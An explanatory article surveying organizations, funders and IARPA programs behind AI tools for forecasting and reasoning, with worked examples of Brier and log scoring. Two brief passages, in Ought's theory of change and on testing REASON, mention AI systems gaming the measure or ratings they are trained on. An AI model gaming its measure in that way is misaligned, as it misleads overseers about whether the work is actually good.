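# Organizations and Funding Programs Building AI for Human Reasoning

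## What these organizations build and how they are paid for

AI for human reasoning, also known as epistemic AI, is the attempt to build AI tools that help people form accurate beliefs and make better decisions, alone or in groups. Some of these tools estimate the probability of future events. Others search and summarise scientific papers, trace a claim to its origin, or help a large group find out what it agrees on. Most of the recent ones run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to produce and analyse language, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The organizations that build these tools are mostly small and are funded by a mixture of government contracts, charitable grants and investors' money.

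The work is older than LLMs. In the early 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events. The most accurate participants became known as superforecasters. In *About*, the introduction to his newsletter, de Neufville writes that he qualified as a superforecaster in that tournament in 2014, forecasts for the company Good Judgment and the platform Metaculus, and is working with a startup, Preseen, on AI forecasting agents.

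People in the field define its scope differently. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI Can Help Humanity Reason Better (with Oly Sourbut)*, a podcast episode from January 2026, covers tools that use AI to strengthen human judgment, which is the narrow definition. Fellows in the *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, a twelve-week program run in 2025 by the separate Future of Life Foundation, worked on "AI tools for coordination and epistemics", where epistemics means how people come to know things. Including coordination broadens the scope considerably, since it brings in software that negotiates or settles disputes. The field also includes AI forecasters, though they fit awkwardly under any of these definitions because the machine makes the estimate and the person only decides what to do with it.

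### Kinds of tool

Forecasting tools produce probabilities for future events, using a crowd of people, an AI system or both. Estimation tools let a person enter uncertain quantities as ranges and get the answer as a range. Literature-review tools find studies on a question and extract their results. Claim-checking tools show a reader where a statement came from and how far to trust it. Deliberation tools collect many people's views and show where they agree or disagree.

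The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows what using an AI forecaster is like. Such a system is usually an ordinary LLM inside a scaffold, a program that leads it through a long research process. The blogger asked a system built by the startup FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three subagents (helper processes that each handle part of the job) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would keep using a preventive nasal spray against a mild illness.

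These systems improved quickly during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models. On 5 September, an AI won the platform's seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, a British startup, also offer conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens first. People choosing between policies usually need conditional forecasts, but a system that scores well on ordinary questions may not do as well on these.

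Of the other kinds, tools for estimation and literature review already exist, but many for claim checking and deliberation have not been built. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes Squiggle as a simple programming language for probabilistic estimation. Ought, the nonprofit lab that built Elicit for literature review, explained that its first version chained together separate LLM tasks such as search, summarization and classification. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), published by the research group Forethought, briefly describes tools that do not yet exist, to prompt someone to build them. One sketch describes software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, and another describes a facilitator that helps groups reach decisions everyone can live with.

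### Four theories of change

A theory of change is an organization's account of how its work is supposed to lead to the result it wants. Four such theories recur in this field, and several organizations hold more than one.

The oldest argument for this work is that it helps officials and researchers make better decisions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, argues that officials in national security or public health often rely on intuition or on vague words like "probably", which could mean 60% or 90%. A numerical probability is clear, and people can check it against what happened. Over many predictions, these checks show whose judgment deserves trust, which improves decisions. Coefficient Giving also has its own grantmakers predict how their grants will turn out. IARPA's intended users were intelligence analysts. Metaculus's charter commits it to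 informing the decisions of people who serve the public good. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which makes Squiggle, had a narrower audience. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) writes that he started it mainly to serve "impactful researchers", above all those in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.

The Future of Life Foundation and Forethought care most about the arrival of advanced AI. They worry that AI will change the world faster than leaders can follow, causing them to misread the situation or fail to act together. Better tools would let leaders keep track of events, make decisions they still endorse later, and coordinate with others. The Future of Life Foundation expects this to calm races between rival developers and to stop small, well-organized groups from exploiting everyone else. It thinks the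 work "could be decisive in averting existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of a collapse without recovery. Forethought is more guarded. It argues that near-term AI can supply the tools in time, but acknowledges that deep disagreements about values would remain and that even a well-informed world might not overcome the challenges.

Ought's theory, the most technical of the four, is about how to build AI systems. Ought distinguished outcome-based systems, which learn from whether the final result was good, from process-based systems, which work in steps that a human can understand and check. (Training or checking a system on its steps is called process supervision.) Ought argued that in the short term, checking the steps is the only option for questions about the distant future or which policy to adopt, because they have no known outcome to train on. In the long term, a much more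 capable system that has learned only from outcomes may find ways to game the measure, while one with visible steps is easier to supervise. Ought also claimed that developers find it hard to leave an entrenched architecture, especially an outcome-based one, so the push for process-based systems had to come early. A popular research assistant that worked in checkable steps would both help its users reason and give other developers an example of a safer design.

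Other tools are meant for the general public. Forethought describes tools for "collective epistemics" that reward honesty by making it easy to see what is trustworthy. If every reader can look up a speaker's record on a topic, and a bad record comes with a warning label, then misleading people has bad consequences for the speaker. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a similar case for shared infrastructure on which anyone can check, compare and debate claims. Forethought also proposes tests that show which AI systems most reliably avoid bias, flattery and manipulation. These tests matter to the wider proposal because readers have little use for an AI fact-checker that may be biased. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter in early 2026, one participant conceded that some applications may have to wait until people can trust the models.

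### Scoring a forecast

Much of the evidence in this field comes as Brier scores. Let p be the forecast probability, and let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a question is (p − o)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions. Lower is better and 0 is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

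The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p scores q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² on average, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so nobody gains on average by exaggerating or hedging. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. It is large for events that are close to a coin toss and small for events that are nearly certain, so a score of 0.15 on one set of questions may reflect more skill than 0.10 on another. Scores can be safely compared only when everyone answered the same questions.

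Some forecasting studies use the original formula, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including the outcome that the event does not happen, so it counts the same gap twice on a yes-or-no question. The 80% forecast then scores 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, and the constant 50% scores 0.50. Scores from these studies need to be halved before they can be compared with the others.

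A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions, by answering every one with the long-run average rate at which such events happen.

Suppose that 60 of 200 events happen. One forecaster says 30% every time, is perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.21. Another gives 90% to 50 of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 happen. This second forecaster is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09. Their scores differ because the second forecaster is better at discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. FutureEval, the benchmark on which Metaculus compares AI models with people, covers accuracy, calibration and discrimination.

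### Money and legal form

Government research contracts can pay large sums, but the agency chooses the problem and funds outside teams only for a fixed period. IARPA worked this way.

A charitable grant pays for a stated purpose and gives the funder no share in the recipient. The funder is often a 501(c)(3), a type of US charity defined in that section of the tax code. It pays no income tax on its charitable income, its donors can deduct their gifts, and it may not pay out profits to owners. Manifund's *Grant Agreement* for a project called Seer, which began in March 2026, is typical in requiring the recipient to use the money "exclusively" for the named purposes unless the charity approves a change in advance. Funders find applicants partly through requests for proposals (RFPs), which are public calls on a stated theme, sometimes a very broad one. One Coefficient Giving call, reposted in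 March 2026 by a University of Washington research center, covered biosecurity, AI for epistemics, forecasting and other areas (CSDE, *Coefficient Giving*, 2026). The recipient does not have to be a charity. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus secured $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for its general running costs.

A project without its own charitable status can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives donations for the project and takes legal responsibility for how the project spends them. Gooen notes that Rethink Priorities has been QURI's fiscal sponsor since 2023.

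Venture investors buy part of a company and hope to sell it later for much more. Early investors often use a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), under which they pay now and receive shares when the company next sells shares at a set price. Unlike a loan, a SAFE has no interest or repayment date. The San Francisco startup incubator announced in *Surplus* (Austin, 2026) offers each company $100,000 on a SAFE with a "post-money cap" of $2 million. The cap is the highest valuation at which the money can convert, so the incubator gets at least $100,000 / $2,000,000, or 5%, of the company as it stands just before the new investors come in. If those investors value the company at $8 million and put in another $2 million, the 5% shrinks to 4% of a company now worth $10 million, and the incubator's $100,000 has become $400,000 on paper. If they value it at only $1 million, the SAFE converts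 at that lower figure, and the incubator holds 10% before the new shares dilute it.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. It can take venture money and pay dividends. Unlike a nonprofit, it does not have to file public documents with the tax authority every year, as Willison (2026) points out about the AI company Anthropic, so outsiders see less of what it does. Metaculus (2022) said it became a PBC because of its work with forecasters, nonprofits, foundations and public agencies.

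Some projects combine nonprofit and for-profit forms. In 2023 the nonprofit Ought sold its intellectual property to a new PBC, Elicit, which took on most of its staff. Ought (2023) reported that a board without conflicts of interest decided to sell, with the help of an independent valuation, and that Ought kept a stake in the company. Elicit had raised $9 million by then. Charitable money can also be invested through a SAFE. Seldon Labs, a PBC that runs an accelerator for AI security startups, raised money this way through Manifund as fiscal sponsor, with any returns going to the funder's balance at Manifund.

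### The main organizations and programs

Several groups in the table changed status during 2026. Others carried on as before. Metaculus, for example, had a Cup season running from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027.

| Name | Start | Legal form | Main product | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IARPA forecasting tournament | 2011 | Government research program | Crowd forecasts for intelligence questions | Ended in 2015 |
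| Good Judgment | 2015 | Company | Forecasts by superforecasters | Active |
| Metaculus | 2015 | Company; PBC since 2022 | Forecasting platform, AI benchmark | Active |
| Ought | 2018 | Nonprofit | Research on process supervision; first version of Elicit | Largely dormant since 2023 |
| QURI | 2019 | Nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor | Squiggle, Guesstimate | Maintenance only since June 2026 |
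| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Nonprofit | Studies of human and AI forecasting | Active |
| Elicit | 2023 | PBC | AI research assistant | Active |
| FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen | from 2023 | Startups | AI forecasters | Active |
| Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund | 2024 | Fund within a philanthropic funder | Grants | Inactive since 30 March 2026; some grants continue through other funds |
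| Future of Life Foundation fellowship | 2025 | Stipend program | Prototypes and roadmaps | First cohort finished in 2025; a second was undecided in early 2026 |
| Forethought's design sketches | 2026 | Publication by a research nonprofit | Descriptions of tools to build | Published in February 2026 |
| Surplus | 2026 | Incubator run by Manifund and Mox, a San Francisco workspace | SAFE investments and mentoring | First program due to end on 16 October 2026 |

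## American intelligence programs on crowds, arguments and machines, from 2010

IARPA is the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It dates from 2006, after the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. IARPA ran the tournament where the first superforecasters emerged.

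IARPA publishes a call for proposals, funds several outside teams at once, sets them the same problems and has the answers scored independently. A team that falls behind can lose its contract before the program ends. IARPA's programs on reasoning began with crowds of forecasters, then gave forecasters statistical models to work with, and later moved on to the arguments in written reports.

### The ACE tournament

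Intelligence analysts forecast all the time, but mostly in words. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* that analysts often avoid numerical estimates. IARPA tried to fix this with Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). It published the call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program*, on 30 June 2010, seeking better ways to get probabilities from many people, combine them and display the result. "Contingent" refers to conditional forecasts.

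Five teams competed. Draper Laboratory led one and said it planned software that would give more weight to people with good records in a particular field, such as politics or economics. Applied Research Associates, a company in North Carolina, worked with seven universities, according to Communications of the ACM. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, won the competition.

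From 2011, IARPA posed about 100 to 150 questions a year on subjects such as the Syrian civil war and the stability of the eurozone. Each team had to recruit hundreds or thousands of forecasters online and submit a collective probability for every open question every day, according to Good Authority's *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*. The official measure was the Brier score, averaged over the days each question was open and then across all questions.

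*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a literature review from the research consultancy Arb, points out that this averaging rewards inflated forecasts whenever a question can close early. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening on the first day of a ten-day question and can't happen after that. If it happens, the question closes and the first day's forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the first day counts for only a tenth of the score. A forecaster who gives the true probability of 50% will therefore do worse on average than one who says 91%. Most real questions are much less extreme, so the distortion was probably small.

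Before ACE, Tetlock ran a long study of expert forecasting, in which 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions and often failed to beat simple statistical models. The study offered no prizes and promised the experts anonymity. In the tournament, his team tried to find out how accurate people could become with help, and randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to see which improved accuracy.

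In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimate how much four things improved forecasts. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the advantage over other research programs. Training in probability and common biases gave about a 10% improvement over no training, and working in teams or prediction markets gave roughly another 10% over working alone. Better statistical methods of combining the forecasts gave a 35% improvement over a plain average. The four figures have different baselines, so they can't simply be added up, but the statistical methods seem to have mattered more than any one of the other three.

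The project also took the top 2% of its forecasters each year, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. Some experts the project consulted expected this to fail, because people who come top partly by luck usually do worse the next time. But the superforecasters did not do worse, and in the second year the average forecast of five teams of 12 beat the accuracy goals IARPA had set for the fourth year. This is good evidence of real skill, though Tetlock and colleagues planned experiments to test how much the flattering title had contributed.

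Reports vary on how much the Good Judgment Project outperformed its comparison groups. Tetlock and colleagues reported that its best method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives margins of 60% over the control group in the first year, 78% in the second, and 30% to 70% over university rivals. A 60% margin means a Brier score 60% lower, such as 0.10 where the control group scored 0.25. According to an essay published by the U.S. Naval Institute, IARPA described the results as a "50-plus percent reduction in error" compared with the state of the art.

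The best method was also on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. That is less impressive if many of the questions were about rare upheavals, since always predicting that they wouldn't happen would also usually be right.

IARPA ended the competition between teams early because of these results, according to a summary of a Good Judgment page on Longterm Wiki. The project kept its funding until 2015. In April 2017 IARPA (2017) announced the release of the project's data, which include millions of forecasts. Outside researchers can now check many of the project's claims.

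### How the project combined forecasts

Suppose three people give an event a 60%, 70% and 80% chance. The plain average is 70%. The Good Judgment Project worked with odds instead. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so these forecasts become odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The logarithms of the odds (log-odds) are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and their average is 0.88. This converts back to a probability of about 71%, close to the plain average.

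The project then extremized the forecast by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1, which pushes the forecast away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%. Doubling 0.88 gives 1.76, which corresponds to odds of 5.8 and a probability of about 85%.

A group can reasonably be more confident than its most confident member, because each person may know something the others don't. If all three started from even odds and then saw separate pieces of evidence, they should multiply their odds: 1.5 × 2.33 × 4 = 14, or 93%. If all three read the same newspaper article, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the answer should stay near 71%. Doubling is a compromise between these cases, and the best multiplier has to be estimated from past data.

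A wrong multiplier makes forecasts much less accurate. If the event happens, a forecast of 85% has a Brier score of 0.02, against 0.09 for 70% (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.72 and 0.49. The 85% forecast scores better on average only if events like this one happen more than about 78% of the time.

This also suggests why superforecasters gained little from the procedure. They had already shared their information within their teams and were less inclined to hedge. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, senior staff at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that aggregation algorithms have generally not improved superforecasters' accuracy by much.

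### Did the volunteers beat the analysts?

The best-known claim about ACE is that its top forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts, even though only the analysts had access to secrets. The columnist David Ignatius published the claim in the Washington Post on 1 November 2013. AI Impacts quotes a similar remark that the project was "25 or 30 percent" ahead of a prediction market of professional analysts.

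The main evidence is a comparison by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues, covering 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They compared the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts on a classified network traded points on the outcome of events, with the project's most accurate polling method. The polling method combined recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, expertise and promising test results, and then extremized the result, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. It scored about 0.15 and the analysts' market about 0.23 (lower is better), a margin of 34.7%.

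The margin is real, but it doesn't show that superforecasters beat analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler confirm that the polling method pooled ordinary volunteers with superforecasters, and that no superforecaster-only market existed that year. They argue indirectly from the following year, when such a market did exist and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the polling method. This is suggestive, but the questions differed between the two years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two were equally accurate.

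A larger problem is that the two sides differed in method as well as in people. Goldstein and colleagues found that the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and that the plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse. So the project's lead nearly disappeared when both groups used a market. The analysts might have done much better if someone had polled them and run the same algorithm on their answers. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the polling method after seeing the results, though they reported that several others came within 2% of it.

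Still, a tie between markets is quite a good result for volunteers without secret information, though it doesn't show how they would do against specialists forecasting in their own field. Analysts chose their own questions, and a commenter on the Arb review observed that a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been guessing the price of the rouble as a break from work. Classified markets also have few traders, which makes their prices less reliable.

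In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the analysts' market with the reports analysts normally produce. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted them on the market. Because the reports expressed forecasts in words, experienced analysts estimated the probability that each forecast implied. The market was more accurate than the reports.

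Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the result depended on the readers. Five analysts had first given their own forecasts and then estimated what the reports meant. The reports' average score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the analyst, and the better forecasters' estimates made the reports look more accurate (the correlation was 0.98). The analysts may have been reading their own views into the text. That possibility makes the study a weak test of the reports, but it is a good reason to put numbers in them.

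### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

ACE relied on people, and IARPA's next forecasting program, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether people would do better with help from statistical models. These were older models that project a series of numbers forward, not the LLM forecasters that startups began to build a few years later. According to *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (2024), one system built for the program, MATRICS, gave people guidance from machine forecasts and then combined the human and machine forecasts.

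The best-documented system is SAGE (Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events), built by a team led from the University of Southern California. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes how SAGE was tested on 398 questions from April to November 2019. A typical question was what gasoline would cost in Nairobi that November. The participants, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, earned $20 for a weekly session of at least five forecasts and could win prizes for accuracy.

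The team randomly assigned 547 people to three versions of its website. The first showed historical data. The second added a forecast from ARIMA, a standard method that extrapolates a series from its own past values and errors. The third also let people choose other models and adjust the forecast. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people from the same pool on a different website that had neither charts nor models.

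Only 177 of the 398 questions had a chart and a model forecast. IARPA's rules made modelling difficult, because the system had to run automatically, sometimes with only a couple of hours' notice of a new data source. Simple models performed better than more elaborate ones.

To make the final forecast, SAGE kept the latest 40% of human forecasts on each question and gave more weight to people with good records, frequent small updates and detailed reasons. It then added the machine. The best version counted a model's forecast as equal to eight people of average skill on questions with a data series and four on the others. If 24 average people put an event at 40% and the model at 80%, the weighted average is (24 × 40 + 8 × 80) / 32 = 50%. If only two people had answered, it would be (2 × 40 + 8 × 80) / 10 = 72%. The model therefore mattered most on questions that few people had bothered with.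 (The real system also adjusted for age and skill, and extremized the result.)

SAGE's best official method had a Brier score of 0.3065, about 10% lower than the best control method's 0.3398. Both scores use the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2. The standardized difference was 0.126, which is small by the usual conventions. IARPA allowed 40 official methods on each side, so each score is the best of many attempts.

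It is unclear how much of that gain came from machines. Benjamin and colleagues reran the competition with parts of the system removed. SAGE's method of combining forecasts, applied only to the control group's people, produced about 31% of the improvement, largely because it extremized less. Adding the people who had used SAGE brought this to 97%, and including the model forecasts in the final average added the last 3%. The models' share might have been larger if they had been added first, and they could also have helped indirectly by improving the forecasts of people who saw them. But adding SAGE's users also doubled the size of the crowd, which would probably have helped even if those users had never seen a model's forecast.

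The individual scores are inconclusive. On average, people in all three SAGE versions did slightly worse than the control group. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw a model forecast did better than skilled forecasters in the control group, with a standardized score of −0.618 versus −0.545 (lower is better). Average forecasters did not benefit. The adjustable version didn't help on those questions either, and people rarely used its extra features. The models seem to have been most useful to people who already knew when to ignore them, and as a low-effort way to cover questions that nobody had time for.

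### CREATE and REASON

Estimating probabilities is a small part of an intelligence analyst's work, most of which goes into writing reports that set out evidence and argue for a conclusion. IARPA's CREATE program (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation), which began around 2017, studied whether groups with the right software could write better-reasoned reports than analysts working in the usual way. It funded four university-led platforms: SWARM at Melbourne, BARD at Monash, TRACE at Syracuse and Co-Arg at George Mason.

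SWARM gave its users a lot of freedom. A group received a problem and a set of documents, and any member could post a draft answer. Others commented on the drafts and rated them, and authors could revise their drafts or borrow from each other's. The group then submitted the draft it rated best. People could contribute a single good objection without writing a report.

BARD was much stricter and had its users build a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the chance of another. Each person first worked alone on a step, such as deciding which facts mattered or estimating how strongly one affected another. They then saw and discussed each other's work and revised their own, and a facilitator put together a group version. The software calculated the resulting probabilities and helped turn them into text.

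An example shows how such a network helps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a factory makes weapons, and a source reports that it does. The source would report this 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The report raises the chance to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A second, independent source of the same quality would raise it to 64%. But if the second source is only repeating the first, the chance should stay at 31%. People often miss this when they read two reports in a row, but anyone building a network has to decide whether to draw an arrow between the sources.

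Both teams published encouraging results. Melbourne compared reports by groups of professional analysts using SWARM with reports by analysts using their normal tools, and the SWARM groups' reasoning got better ratings. Monash gave invented problems with calculable answers to groups using BARD and to people working alone, and the BARD groups did better. Neither experiment isolates the software's effect, because groups often do better than individuals even without special software. It's also easier to show that BARD helps on problems built around Bayesian reasoning than on a real intelligence question, for which nobody knows the right Bayesian network.

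IARPA's next program, REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), is meant to help one analyst with one draft instead of using a crowd. IARPA's *REASON* compares it to a grammar checker that comments on evidence and reasoning instead of grammar. It would point out relevant evidence that the analyst hasn't considered, including evidence against the conclusion, and identify where the argument is strong or weak, but it would not write the report. According to HSToday, the call for proposals defined weak reasoning as reasoning that fails to support the judgment or contains logical flaws.

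IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites the case of "Curveball", the source behind nearly all American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. He had made up his claims, and evidence against him either carried too little weight or never reached policymakers. Software that prompted analysts to look for other support at the right moment might have helped, but it could not have used evidence that nobody had entered.

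IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the REASON technology, with an independent team testing whether it improved reports. *Army, IARPA release REASON BAA*, in Intelligence Community News, reported that IARPA and the Army Research Office released the call on 20 March 2023, with proposals due on 8 May. On that schedule, the work would run into 2027. The program manager, Steven Rieber, thought the technology stood "a very good chance of becoming a reality". IARPA's public program page marks the call as closed but lists no winning teams or results.

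REASON will be harder to test than ACE, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right but not whether an argument was sound. The testers have to rely on expert ratings or on made-up problems with known answers, and a tool could learn to get high ratings without making analysts any more likely to be right.

### What the agencies kept

Very little of the forecasting work entered regular use. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) examines what happened to ACE's methods and to the analysts' prediction market, which IARPA had launched in 2010 with an office of the Director of National Intelligence. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on that market, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited it.

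The market struggled partly because no agency took lasting responsibility for it. IARPA does research, so another agency has to take over anything that works. The National Intelligence Council ran the market for a while and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their mandate. The funding ran out in 2020. ACE's polling methods had even less effect. The project's training material circulated among analysts, but none of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the polls in a finished report.

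Sixty percent of interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics. Analysts had no professional reason to use the tools, and some had a reason to avoid them, since a numerical record would show when they had been wrong. No office was assigned to introduce the tools either. "When everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible," one interviewee said. Ignorance of how accurate the tools were was cited by 48%. One analyst had thought the market was a pastime for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job". Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and 8% mentioned distrust of methods they couldn't follow.

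The other common answer, given by 56%, was that decision-makers weren't interested. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. Another thought forecasters had made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful" by choosing questions that were easy to score. If they are right, the theory that clear probabilities lead officials to better decisions has a serious problem, because officials would leave even perfect forecasts mostly unread if those forecasts didn't answer their questions.

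These percentages are rough. Most interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects, and Samotin and colleagues took the figures from answers to a question about how to make new projects last, not about why the old ones failed. Hardly anyone used the tools regularly, so complaints about using them would be rare in any case. But the low readership is well established, and some interviewees attributed it to officials wanting to know why a forecast was 70%, which neither the market nor the polls explained. CREATE and REASON at least address that complaint.

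According to Arc Digital, the American platforms inspired Cosmic Bazaar, a British government forecasting tournament that ranks its users by accuracy. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, examined how to bring forecasting back into the US government. The challenges it lists include deciding where in the bureaucracy to put a platform, whether to use polls or markets, and who writes the questions.

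Sixty percent of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed would require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others expected analysts to treat such a rule as a formality. The interviewees agreed more widely that the tools needed a senior official who wanted them and controlled a budget. One thought that a few stories of a forecast changing a top-level decision would persuade analysts more than any careful study of accuracy.

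## Forecasting platforms and research institutes, from 2015

Crowd forecasting continued outside government after IARPA's tournament ended in 2015. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others from the winning team founded Good Judgment as a company that year. In November, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astronomer Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright started Metaculus, which also became a company.

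### Two ways to pay for a crowd

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters and trains staff at companies and public agencies. Its theory of change, the oldest in the field, is that clear probabilities lead to better decisions. It also runs GJ Open, a free public site where, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, people can post their reasoning and challenge each other's. Its recent question sets cover armed conflict, elections and *The Economist*'s annual preview of the year ahead, as well as Formula 1 and film awards. Questions about motor races have little use for policy, but they resolve quickly, and regular feedback helps forecasters improve.

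The weak points of this business are price and speed. According to Astral Codex Ten, hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. An AI forecaster can produce a forecast in minutes.

Metaculus depends more on philanthropy. It received $5.5 million in 2022 and, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, another $2.75 million in April 2024. It also earns money by running tournaments for clients, hosting private forecasting sites and hiring out its Pro Forecasters, a team it began recruiting after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The company wants to build "epistemic infrastructure", meaning forecasts that anyone can consult for free, like a weather service. In its first nine years, its users made about 1.9 million predictions on some 10,000 questions.

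Metaculus now offers machine forecasts alongside the crowd's. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania tries out Autocast, a Metaculus tool that forecasts almost any question a user types in. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* announces a $10,000 contest that AI agents may enter and win. Metaculus posts its own AI forecast on every question.

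### From an idea to a score on Metaculus

Any logged-in user can propose a question, though Metaculus staff launch many themselves. The hard part is writing the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what the answer turned out to be. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that Tetlock devised, in which a question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say for certain whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, but a question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 passes. The guidelines also advise question writers to say what happens if their data source disappears.

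Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. This saves staff time but favours easily scored topics with a published number. Critics complained of the same bias in IARPA's tournament.

Volunteer moderators elected by users review each proposal and ask for changes, usually within a week or two. Each published question has an opening date, a closing date after which nobody can change a forecast, and an estimated resolution date.

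On Metaculus, forecasters set a slider to a probability and can move it until the question closes. The site hides the crowd's forecast at first so that the earliest answers don't influence everyone else's. In tournaments, this also stops people from earning a decent score by copying the crowd.

The site then shows the Community Prediction, a median of the current forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. A median is the middle value, so one extreme forecast has little effect on it. In the company's example, which leaves out the weighting, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When the user who forecast 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts.

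Metaculus used to calculate a second forecast alongside the Community Prediction, using a model that weighted and calibrated each user separately. On questions that resolved in 2021, the model's Brier score was 0.107 and the Community Prediction's was 0.108. The Good Judgment Project gained far more from its algorithms, though it compared them with a plain average of all forecasts, which is easier to beat. Metaculus retired the model in November 2024.

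Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. They resolve it as Yes or No, mark it "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or annul it if the question itself no longer works, for instance because one of its assumptions turned out to be false. Nobody gets a score on an ambiguous or annulled question. Metaculus also uses annulment for conditional forecasts. It asks for one forecast if the condition holds and another if it doesn't, then annuls the one that didn't apply and scores only the other.

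The scores are based on the log score, ln p, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. It is 0 for a forecast of 100% and falls without limit as p approaches 0. Like the Brier score, it rewards honest forecasts, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who goes from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.01 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't.

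Users see two versions of the log score, the Baseline score and the Peer score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. On a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast therefore always scores 0, while an 80% forecast scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Both scores are averaged over the time the question is open.

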